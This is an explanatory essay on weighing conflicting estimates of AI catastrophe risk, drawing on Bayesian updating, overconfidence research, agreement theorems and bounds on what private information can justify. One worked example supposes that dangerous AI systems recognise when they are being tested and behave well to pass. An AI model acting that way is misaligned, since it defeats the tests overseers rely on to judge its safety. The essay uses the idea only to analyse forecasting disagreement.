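# Private Information or Bias: How to Judge Conflicting Estimates of AI Risk

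## What separates an overconfident estimate from a well-informed one?

An AI risk estimate is the probability that someone gives for a stated AI harm by a stated date. Researchers, executives and forecasters often call this number "p(doom)", and their estimates differ widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99% and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

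Estimates still differ widely when both sides state the event and the deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A few months earlier the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, had asked a panel of AI experts about a lesser disaster, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly.

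These figures conflict more sharply than they appear to. Anything that killed everyone by 2036 would also have killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so a consistent forecaster must think the second event at least as likely as the first. Yet Hubinger's estimate for extinction by 2036 is at least twice the experts' estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. Automated forecasts are close to the experts'. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI programs put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

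Hubinger may know something that the panel does not. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that executives and senior researchers there voice fears in private that they soften for the press. Hubinger's high number may instead come from bias. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of stock market debuts, as PinkNews reported in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). The academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, deny that people who forecast AI catastrophe have any special knowledge. Similarly, the panel may have given a low number because it has good reasons for calm that Hubinger has missed, or because it is complacent.

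### Evidence, bias and noise in one example

Suppose a town has 1,000 boilers, and 100 of them have a hidden crack. Someone who knows only this should give any one boiler a 10% chance of being cracked. This 10% is the prior, the probability before taking a piece of evidence into account. An inspector has a detector that rings at 90% of cracked boilers and at 10% of sound ones. The ring or silence is a signal, which is evidence about the event that one forecaster observes.

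Across the whole town, the detector rings at 90 cracked boilers and 90 sound ones, so after a ring the inspector should put the chance of a crack at 50%. It stays silent at 10 cracked boilers and 810 sound ones, so after a silence the chance is 10 in 820, or about 1.2%. These probabilities, which take the evidence into account, are called posteriors. Bayes' rule converts a prior into a posterior by finding, among all the cases in which the signal would appear, the share in which the event is true.

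When a crack detector rings at a boiler, an inspector who hears it puts the chance of a crack at 50%, while a townsman who doesn't hear it says 10%. Neither has made a mistake. Both are calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match frequencies. A tenth of all boilers have cracks, and so do half of those that set off the detector. The two differ only in private information, which is relevant evidence that one forecaster has and another lacks. They also have a common prior, since they would give the same probability if both had heard the ring.

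Bias is a systematic tendency to estimate too high or too low, given the evidence. An inspector who says 75% after every ring of this detector is biased. Noise is variation in estimates that neither the evidence nor bias explains. An inspector who says 25% after a ring on some days and 75% on others is noisy, and each of those estimates is wrong even though their average is right.

If inspectors disagree about how likely boilers are to be cracked, opening 1,000 of them would show whose estimate is most accurate. Opening just one would show very little, because finding a crack is compatible with estimates of 10%, 50% and 75%. Human extinction presents the same problem, since it can happen only once, and nobody would be left afterwards to check the estimates.

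### Three meanings of overconfidence

People on each side of the AI dispute call the other side overconfident, and the word has at least three meanings. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that psychologists had been using it for all three. Overestimation is thinking too well of one's own performance or chances, as when a student believes that five of ten quiz answers were right but only three were. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student expects the best score in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

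For risk estimates, the second and third meanings of overconfidence matter most. A forecaster who trusts a private view over everyone else's may be showing overplacement. A forecaster whose probability is closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence warrants is showing overprecision. Low estimates are at least as prone to this as high ones, because someone who says 0.1% claims to be surer of the outcome than someone who says 10%. So Hubinger's estimate could be much too high without being overprecise. It is extreme only in being far from where most other people start, which is what "extreme" means from here on.

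Moore and Healy also showed that errors in self-assessment need not come from vanity. They had 82 people take 18 quizzes of ten questions each, and paid them for good scores and for accurate guesses about those scores. On easy quizzes, participants averaged 8.86 right answers and believed they had 8.64. On hard ones, they averaged 0.71 and believed they had 1.50. A fixed habit of self-flattery cannot explain why the same people underestimated themselves on easy quizzes and overestimated themselves on hard ones, but imperfect information can. People who are unsure of their score combine a gut feeling about it with the score they expected beforehand, so they guess too low when they do very well and too high when they do very badly. Moore and Healy did not conclude that people reason perfectly, and their theory explains little about overprecision.

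### How most drivers can rightly think themselves better than average

*Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) argues that most people in a population can place themselves in its top half even if all of them are purely rational. Such data had made overplacement look like the easiest of the three to prove, because only half of a population can be in its top half, so some people seemed to be fooling themselves.

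Their example, which Benoît and Dubra set out in an earlier version, *Overconfidence?* (2007), concerns drivers of three skill levels, equally common. In a given period a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5, and a high-skilled driver never. At first nobody knows their own level. Then everyone drives for one period. With 900 drivers, the expected result is this:

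| Skill | Drivers | Had an accident | Had no accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Medium | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| High | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Total | 900 | 360 | 540 |

Of the 540 drivers without an accident, 300 are highly skilled, so each of the 540 should see a 5/9 chance of being in the top third of the population. Each has an expected accident rate of 2/9, compared with 2/5 for drivers as a whole. On any reasonable reading, all 540, or 60% of the 900 drivers, should claim to be better than average. Sixty of them are low-skilled drivers who got lucky, and they are wrong about themselves even though they drew the right conclusion from their evidence.

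The claims look impossible only because a ranking omits most of what each person believes. Drivers who had an accident give themselves no chance of being highly skilled, while the other 60% give themselves a 5/9 chance. The average across all drivers is therefore 60% of 5/9, or one third, which is the true share of highly skilled drivers.

That averaging also gives a test that rational people cannot fail. In Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, it takes this form: if a fraction *x* of people each see at least a probability *q* of being in the top fraction *y*, then *x* times *q* cannot exceed *y*. The 900 drivers pass, with nothing to spare. The American drivers in a well-known 1981 study by Svenson do not. There 82.5% put themselves in the top 30%, and if each of them meant at least an even chance, the product is 41%,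 well over the limit of 30%. (Whether they did mean that is unclear, since Svenson asked only for a ranking.)

Benoît and colleagues tested for overplacement, the tendency to overrate oneself relative to others. People chose between winning $10 if their quiz score ranked high enough and winning $10 on a draw of poker chips with known odds, so their choices revealed how likely they thought they were to rank that high. The two experiments, both with easy quizzes, found real overplacement, though not on every test. Two earlier experiments with a sound design had found none. So the bias exists, but the fact that most people rate themselves above average doesn't prove it.

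The parallel with AI risk is limited because the test relies on knowing in advance that exactly 30% of drivers are in the top 30%. Nobody has such a figure for catastrophes, and AI forecasters may well not share a prior, as the drivers do. Shendruk emphasizes the missing base rate and concludes that these estimates are hunches with a percent sign. But the lack of a base rate doesn't show that every forecaster has the same evidence, only that the easiest way of checking is unavailable.

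### Why more evidence means more extreme estimates

In Moore and Healy's model, a person's best estimate is a weighted average of what they expected beforehand and what the signal suggests:

estimate = *w* × prior + (1 − *w*) × signal

Here *w* is the variance of the signal's error divided by the total variance of the signal. Suppose a student expected 5 out of 10, true scores have a variance of 4, and the student's gut feeling after the quiz is 9. If the error in that feeling also has a variance of 4, *w* is one half and the student should guess 7. If the error variance is only 1, *w* is one fifth and the student should guess 8.2. A student who knows the score exactly should say 9. A reasonable person moves further from the starting point when the evidence is better.

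The same is true of probabilities. The townsman, who has no detector, estimates 10% for every boiler. The inspector's estimates differ from 10% by 14 percentage points on average, and they are more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.055 compared with 0.090 for the townsman's. An inspector who stayed near 10% to seem moderate would be ignoring information from the detector.

The biased inspector says 75% after every ring. A second inspector has a more accurate instrument, which rings at the same 90 cracked boilers but at only 30 sound ones. After a ring, this inspector should also say 75%, because 90 of the 120 boilers that make the instrument ring are cracked. Someone who hears only the number can't tell which inspector is biased.

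However, more evidence does not always mean more alarm. The first detector stays silent at 820 boilers out of 1,000, so more than four times in five the inspector ends up less worried than the townsman. Weighted by how often each occurs, the inspector's estimates of 50% after a ring and 1.2% after silence average out to the original 10%. Before looking, nobody can expect good evidence to raise their estimate on average. A high estimate therefore does not show that a forecaster has seen more evidence. Colleagues who all give high estimates may still have a good reason, since they may all have heard the same ring.

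### What counts as private information

Secrets are the obvious example of private information. An AI company's staff can study models that the public has never used. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. A confidential fact like this may take one sentence to pass on, but staff need permission to share it.

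Much of what counts as private information is public but takes a long time to learn. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one. An outsider could form a view on that from published alignment research, but the reading would take months, and few people who give a risk estimate have done it.

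Tacit skill is harder to pass on, because those who have it cannot put it fully into words. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are offering a gut feeling. Critics take the remark as an admission that the numbers are meaningless, but in Moore and Healy's model a gut feeling is the signal. The student leaving the exam has only that to go on, and it carries some information. How much it carries depends on its error, and measuring that error requires a record of past gut feelings and their results, which nobody has for extinction.

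The last kind is an argument that others have not heard. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who had never considered that possibility might lower their estimate on hearing it, without learning any new fact. Bayes' rule is awkward to apply to arguments because it assumes that people already see everything that follows from what they know, which they don't. A good argument can change a careful person's estimate as much as a leaked document can. But arguments are also the easiest of the four kinds to share, so an unheard argument does little to justify a disagreement that has survived years of public debate.

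### Knowing the speed and knowing the danger

A forecaster can be well informed about how fast AI is advancing and poorly informed about whether it will cause a catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2050. This estimate covers only the speed of progress, so a forecaster could accept it and still think catastrophe very unlikely or close to certain.

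The panel's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures, and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and the only possibilities, should estimate 3%. If they then saw an unreleased model that made them certain progress would be rapid, their estimate should rise to 5%. Private information about speed could not raise it any further, so reaching Hubinger's 10% would require a different view of what happens once progress is rapid.

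This arithmetic is rough, because medians taken from many people need not add up to one person's coherent view, and because an insider might expect progress even faster than the survey's rapid scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Faster progress also adds some danger itself, since the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that it leaves society less time to adapt. Still, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, their different short-term expectations did not explain most of the disagreement.

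Hubinger's reasons include claims about both speed and danger. He called the risk from existing models low and said he worried about rapid advances and AI that improves itself, which is largely a claim about speed. He also cited the lack of a plan for alignment, which is a claim about danger. An Anthropic employee plainly has better evidence than most people about speed. The advantage is much less obvious for danger, because a current model, even a secret one, is at best indirect evidence of how a far more capable successor would behave.

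## Should people who know each other's estimates still disagree?

Suppose the boiler inspector hears the detector ring and tells the townsman only the resulting estimate of 50%. The townsman knows that inspectors carry detectors, so he can work out that this one must have rung. If he trusts the inspector, he should raise his own estimate from 10% to 50%.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior for an event, and their posteriors are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

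Besides a common prior, the theorem requires both people to be Bayesians, meaning that they revise the prior by Bayes' rule without mistakes. It also requires common knowledge of the estimates, which is more than each person knowing the other's number. If the two people are Ann and Ben, Ann must know Ben's estimate, Ben must know that she knows it, Ann must know that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end. People usually acquire common knowledge by saying things openly to each other.

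A block of theatre seats, some of them red, can illustrate the proof. Each seat is a possible state of the world, all seats are equally likely, and the event happens in the red ones. Ann knows which row the true seat is in, and Ben knows which column. If it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 1/3, then a third of the seats in every row must be red, and therefore a third of the whole block. If it is common knowledge that Ben's estimate is 1/2, then half of every column must be red, and therefore half of the block. The block can't be both one-third and one-half red, so these two estimates can't both be common knowledge.

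In general, let *P* be the set of states that remain possible given what Ann and Ben commonly know. Ann's information divides *P* into pieces, and in each piece the event *A* has the same probability, *q*₁. Adding up her pieces gives

p(*A* and *P*) = *q*₁ × p(*P*)

Ben's information divides the same *P* differently, and adding up his pieces gives *q*₂ × p(*P*), so *q*₁ = *q*₂. This argument needs a common prior because both sums must use the same p. If Ann and Ben weighted the seats differently, she could find a third of the block red while he found half.

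### How two people can agree without describing their evidence

The theorem does not describe how Ann and Ben reach the agreement it requires. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that Ann and Ben only have to keep announcing their estimates and revising them. If their information distinguishes a finite number of possibilities, they will agree after a finite number of rounds.

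An example with nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, shows the process. Someone draws a card at random, and Ann and Ben estimate the probability that it is a 3 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in the group 1–4 or 5–8, or is a 9. Both know these rules. The card is a 1, so Ann knows it is a 1, 2 or 3 and estimates 1/3. Ben knows it is a 1, 2, 3 or 4 and estimates 1/2. In each round they announce their estimates at the same time.

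| Round | Ann | Ben | Cards that both then know to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Ann and Ben knew each other's estimates before the first round, and they still disagreed. Ann knew that Ben would say 1/2, because the cards 1, 2 and 3 are all in his first group. Ben knew that Ann would say 1/3, because she would say that for any card from 1 to 6. But their estimates were not common knowledge. As far as Ben could tell, the card might be a 4, and in that case Ann would not have known whether his estimate was 1/2 or 0.

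Ben's announcement removes that doubt. If the card were a 4, Ann would have known from the start that it was a 4, 5 or 6. On hearing 1/2, she would have realised it was a 4 and announced 100% in the second round. Instead she repeats 1/3, so Ben concludes that the card is not a 4 and moves to 1/3 himself. They now agree, although neither has said which group the card was in.

Two people can agree without having used all their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives an example in which two people each roll a fair die in secret. Both put the chance that they rolled the same number at 1/6, and both know this, so announcing their estimates changes nothing. Yet if both rolled a 6, showing each other the dice would raise their estimate to 100%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, each roll leads to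 a slightly different estimate, so an exact estimate reveals the roll. But people who forecast AI catastrophe give round numbers such as 10% or 1%, which reveal much less.

A single estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example of Aumann's, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and sees one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Someone who sees three heads and one tail should also say 2/3. A listener who hears only "2/3" doesn't know whether the speaker saw one toss or four, and so can't tell at first how far to move their own estimate.

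### Why private information explains lasting disagreement badly

Private information is a good explanation for why people disagree at first, but a poor one for why they still disagree long after their estimates are public. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, outsiders learn something about the evidence he has seen. If they think he is honest and reasons well from a prior like their own, they should move towards his estimate even without seeing that evidence. He should likewise move towards their lower estimates if he thinks the same of them. If they still disagree after years of public argument, private evidence alone is unlikely to be the reason.

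Real disagreements are also too predictable. In an example from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It could be 85% or 95%, but she cannot predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers, because her 90% already takes account of what he said. Yet Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate of doom is 99.99%, can safely predict that Yann LeCun's next estimate will be lower than his own.

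Lack of time is a poor excuse for continuing to disagree. Aaronson, a computer scientist, proved that for two people to come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, they need to exchange only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. A 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points takes about a thousand bits, which is less than a paragraph of text, and a 99% chance of coming within one point takes about a million bits, or roughly 20,000 words. Before he proved this, Aaronson had expected to find that honest people disagree because agreement would take absurdly long conversations.

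This result is weaker for AI risk than it looks, because estimates of 10% and 1% are already within ten points of each other. Aaronson's procedure for imitating perfect Bayesians is also impractical, as he admits, because its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million when ε is 0.1. More recent theorems, which *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends, require only certain kinds of calibration, not full Bayesian rationality. But forecasters check their calibration by comparing estimates with outcomes, which they can't do for human extinction.

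People who keep disagreeing after exchanging estimates are not necessarily irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) showed in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite series of estimates could come from two perfect Bayesians, provided nobody claims certainty. An expert could say 75% three times while a student answers 25%, 25% and then 75%. The expert never moves because the student's estimates give the expert no new information. An insider who ignores every critic could be in the same position. However, a long standoff of this kind requires a special arrangement of evidence, and Aaronson's result implies that people with a common prior should rarely have one.

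### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

If the theorem is right, it is odd that people disagree so much. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) imagine John and Mary looking out of different windows at a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to favour her own impression just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them should give her impression more weight. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they should pool what they know about that too.

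Cowen and Hanson argue that this conclusion holds even when people are imperfect. John and Mary can have many biases, as long as some part of each of them corrects for these, much as a good chief executive allows for the biases of subordinates. If each sees only a small chance that the other is lying or has misunderstood, their estimates can continue to differ, but only slightly.

The common prior is the only assumption that the theorem cannot do without, and Cowen and Hanson think that people violate it by believing, before they have any evidence, that they reason better than others. Combined with chance influences, such as mood or how someone first heard about a subject, this belief produces endless disagreements. Yet the same people object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager trusts his own judgement over that of better-qualified engineers. Cowen and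 Hanson therefore call most disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a rule they hold everyone else to, not that they lie.

"Are Disagreements Honest?" offers uneven evidence for self-favouring beliefs. It cites a survey in which 94% of professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. If each professor meant only that they were more likely than not to be in the top half, Benoît and Dubra's test gives 94% × 50% = 47%. That is below the 50% who can be in the top half, so the professors could all be rational. The paper also cites a survey of sociologists, which is much stronger evidence. Almost half expected to become one of the ten leading people in their field. If they meant at least an even chance, the product is nearly a quarter, which is far more than the share of sociologists who can be in the top ten.

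Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who want to reason as Bayesians but lack the computing power. If they have a common prior and meet some easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about the average error in someone's reasoning across all possible states of the world. That average is the same whichever state is the true one, so private information about the world has no bearing on it. If AI forecasters resemble Hanson's agents, a lasting dispute about catastrophe is a dispute about whose reasoning is worse, which an unpublished test result would not resolve.

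### Can reasonable people start from different priors?

The economist John Harsanyi held that people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. Many people reject this. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let everyone have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice treats both as personal. He also considered using Aumann's theorem to argue against common priors. Apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that makes this impossible is likely to be wrong.

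Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, replies that people must also have beliefs about how they got their priors. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one thinks the universe is finite and the other thinks it is infinite. Hanson uses the term pre-prior for what each would have believed before learning which prior they would get. A consistent astronomer's actual prior should equal their pre-prior updated on who got which prior. If an astronomer thinks the two priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, then a swap would tell the astronomer nothing about that size, so both priors must assign the same probability to a finite universe.

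To keep a different prior, each astronomer must therefore believe that their own prior correlates with the truth in a way that the other's does not. Genetic differences don't justify that belief, since whether a child inherits a gene for optimism doesn't depend on whether the universe, or the future of AI, warrants optimism. On Hanson's argument, a forecaster who traces a high estimate of AI risk to a pessimistic temperament should stop relying on that temperament, and so should a forecaster who traces a low estimate to an optimistic one.

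Aaronson is not persuaded, because he thinks that understanding what one would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior, and that having different priors is part of what makes people different people. He does not conclude that every prior is rational, since then almost any belief could be rational too. There is still no settled rule for which priors are acceptable. But "we have different priors" is a weak defence of an AI risk estimate on its own, because people form their opinions about AI from what they read, whom they work with and what they see, and much of that is evidence they could share.

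### When the same evidence means different things

People can also disagree about what the evidence shows. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site suggests that the programme exists, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, they should begin to suspect their instruments. The number of findings needed to raise that suspicion depends on how much someone trusted the instruments to begin with.

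Safety tests on AI systems could work in the same way. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think 200 out of every 1,000 possible AI systems are dangerous. Both expect a safe system to pass every test. They agree that some dangerous systems would recognise that they were being tested and behave well, while the rest would fail half the time. The optimist thinks 2 of the 200 dangerous systems could recognise tests, and the pessimist thinks 100 could.

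A new system now passes a long series of tests. Both people rule out the dangerous systems that cannot recognise tests. The optimist is left with 800 safe systems and 2 dangerous ones, and puts the chance of danger at about 0.25%. The pessimist is left with 800 safe systems and 100 dangerous ones, and puts it at 11%. Another thousand passes would change neither estimate. Both people are nearly certain that the system will pass the next test too, so testing it further cannot show who is right.

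Acemoglu and colleagues proved that people can be almost certain that they themselves will learn the truth, yet also almost certain that their beliefs will end up far apart. This can happen however small their doubts about what the evidence means, but it depends on the form of those doubts. Disagreement can last if people keep a fair amount of probability on unlikely readings of the evidence, but it disappears if that probability falls off fast enough, as it does in a normal distribution. Beliefs may also converge for a long time before they diverge again, so temporary agreement doesn't prove that a dispute is over.

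### Which explanation best fits AI risk

Distrust is part of the reason people who know each other's estimates still disagree. Insiders may exaggerate their fears for marketing, as Wendy Hall suspects, or soften them for the press, as Jacob Coxon says, so an outsider who hears 10% cannot tell whether to adjust the figure down or up. Such doubts can sustain disagreement even when they are unjustified. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows that two people can share a prior, reason correctly and know each other's estimates, yet disagree, if it is not common knowledge between them that both reason correctly. Cowen and Hanson's point that small doubts permit only small gaps between estimates does not rule out large gaps here, because these doubts are large.

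But distrust mainly explains why outsiders do not adopt insiders' estimates. It explains much less of the disagreement among people who have no reason to mislead each other, such as the 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Most of their disagreement did not come from different short-term expectations. We would expect this if they read the same evidence differently, as the optimist and the pessimist do when they predict the same test results but disagree about the danger.

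Different readings of the evidence therefore best explain why the dispute over AI risk has lasted, although they are not the only cause. They also explain why publishing private information may do more to settle disagreement about the speed of AI progress than about its danger. If a new model can do a month of a programmer's work in a day, people on both sides will take this as a sign of rapid progress, so private information about speed should stop causing disagreement soon after it becomes public. Current models are only indirect evidence of danger, so people could still disagree about danger even after every secret test result was released.

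Both sides must still answer Hanson's challenge. The optimist and the pessimist have different priors about how dangerous systems behave in tests, and each should give the other a reason for theirs. They would also do better to investigate that question than to run more of the same tests, because it is their crux, and answering it would bring their estimates together. Both estimates would fall almost to zero if they learned that no dangerous system could recognise a test, and would go back to 20% if they learned that every dangerous system could.

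## How large a gap can private information explain?

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and an insider who has seen a company's unpublished tests puts it at 20%. Even without seeing the tests, the outsider can work out that tests of any kind would justify such a high figure at most one time in twenty.

Extra evidence cannot change a calibrated estimate on average. Imagine 2,000 situations that look the same to an outsider, who gives each a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the outsider is calibrated, 20 will end in catastrophe. An insider who has the outsider's evidence and more can sort the situations into groups, but sorting does not change the number of catastrophes. If the insider is also calibrated and gives each situation in one group a 20% chance, a fifth of that group must end in catastrophe. Since there are only 20 catastrophes, the group can hold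 at most 100 situations, or 5% of the total. It can be that large only if it contains every catastrophe, which means the insider must give the other 1,900 situations a 0% chance.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the outsider's estimate, and let *s* be the share of cases in which the insider's evidence justifies an estimate of *a* or more. Those cases alone contribute at least *s* × *a* to the insider's average, and that average must equal *p*. So

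*s* ≤ *p* / *a*

The estimates one person might reach after seeing evidence must average, weighted by their probability, to the person's estimate beforehand. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is the only restriction, so some body of evidence could produce any spread of estimates that meets it.

In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. If the experts knew everything the superforecasters knew and more, the chance that their extra evidence would justify an estimate of 3% or higher was at most 0.38/3, or about 13%. In the institute's project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics' median was 0.12%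 and the worried group's was 20%, so the same limit is 0.12/20, or 0.6%. Extra evidence on the worried side could therefore explain the first gap, but it is a very poor explanation of the second.

Evidence can lower a high estimate much more easily than it can raise a low one, so it matters a great deal which side has the extra evidence. Someone at 20% thinks there will probably be no catastrophe, and so should expect good evidence to show this most of the time. The same argument, applied to the chance of *no* catastrophe, implies that someone at 20% could have up to an 80% chance of learning something that justifies an estimate of 0.12% or less. For a fall from 3% to 0.38%, the limit is 97%. Neither gap would be surprising if the sceptics were the better-informed side.

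The limit also applies to everything a person will learn in the future. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that someone whose estimate is 1% today should see at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. A sceptic at 0.12% should therefore be at least 99.4% sure that no future model, accident or argument will ever justify an estimate of 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, should be at least 99% sure that his estimate will never fall to 99%. Anyone who is less confident than this about their future estimates should change their current one.

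### When the limit misleads

The outsider may be miscalibrated, in which case *p* is the wrong starting point. In 2021, for example, Carlsmith published a 5% estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and soon afterwards more than doubled it. Under the *p*/*a* rule, the chance of such a rise was less than half. Carlsmith allows that worrying evidence may have arrived in the meantime, but thinks the 5% may simply have been a mistake.

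The 5% also fitted badly with Carlsmith's estimate of a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by 2070. If all the danger comes from such systems, the two figures imply a risk of 5/65, or 7.7%, once the systems exist. Evidence about the speed of AI progress could therefore have raised the 5% estimate to at most 7.7%. To get above 10%, Carlsmith had to change the estimate of how dangerous the systems would be.

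Group medians cause a different problem, because a median is not one person's belief. If the median of a group of insiders is 3%, half of them might say 3% and the other half 0%, so their average could be as low as 1.5%. Averages, not medians, must match the outsider's estimate in the long run, so the limits double, from 13% to 25% for the first gap and from 0.6% to 1.2% for the second. The outsiders' median can also be too low. If a few superforecasters gave high estimates and the group's evidence as a whole supported 1% rather than 0.38%, the limit for the first gap would be 33% even before doubling.

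Finally, the limit applies to a forecaster the listener picked in advance, not to whoever turns out to be most alarmed. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) describes a case where the difference between the two is very large. Suppose 99 people each have an alarm that only they can hear, and 100 of 10,000 situations are disasters. In a disaster, all 99 alarms ring. In each of the other 9,900 situations, exactly one alarm rings, and each person gets 100 of these false alarms. Each person therefore hears 200 rings, half of them in real disasters, and rightly puts the chance of disaster at 50% after each ring.

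Each person says 50% only 2% of the time, which is exactly the limit, *p*/*a*. Yet in each of the 10,000 situations, at least one of the 99 people says 50%. A newspaper that always quoted the most worried expert would print 50% every day about a risk of 1%, even though every expert it quoted was calibrated. So a high estimate is much weaker evidence if the person who gave it became known for giving it.

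### Which way the gap should run

Any single high estimate could be the rare case in which the evidence justifies it, but that explanation is less plausible for a long series of high estimates. Over many unrelated questions, a calibrated insider's estimates should have the same average as a calibrated outsider's, so extra information should lower some estimates and raise others.

Upward and downward changes in confidence need not be equally common. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This person will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point, which is balanced by a 1% chance of falling by 99 points. When an event is unlikely, evidence usually lowers the estimate a little and occasionally raises it a lot. The boiler inspector hears a ring at only 18% of boilers, so the chance that the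 inspector's estimates would be higher than the townsman's at five randomly chosen boilers in a row is about 1 in 5,300.

People who know more about rare disasters should therefore be less worried than outsiders about most of them. If AI company employees gave higher estimates than outsiders for every unlikely harm, private information would be a poor explanation for the gap.

Bayesians with a common prior, such as Alice and Bob in the example about quantum computers, cannot tell each other which way they will next disagree. Hanson (2002) proved this in *Disagreement is unpredictable*. This holds because, across all the states of the world compatible with what is common knowledge between them, Alice's estimate and her forecast of Bob's next estimate have the same average, so the differences between them average zero. If it were common knowledge that the difference was never negative, it would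 have to be zero in every state, because numbers that are never negative can average zero only if all of them are zero.

Unlike Aumann's agreement theorem, this result does not require the conversation to have ended, and it holds even if Bob is about to receive new private information. That makes it easier to apply to AI, where new evidence arrives all the time.

A gap that always runs one way therefore suggests bias, different priors or selection. Selection need not involve any mistake. Suppose inspectors who hear silence go home and those who hear a ring stay at their boilers. Everyone still at work says 50%, and all of them are calibrated, but as a group they are always more worried than the town. Likewise, people who found the arguments for AI risk convincing may have gone to work on AI safety, while those who found them weak did something else.

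This test works for AI only if the questions are unrelated. Questions about extinction by 2050, extinction by 2100 and permanent loss of human control are nearly the same, and one piece of evidence would move all three answers together. Questions about the result of a particular safety test, the date of a product release or the number of security breaches would work better, because an insider has separate evidence about each.

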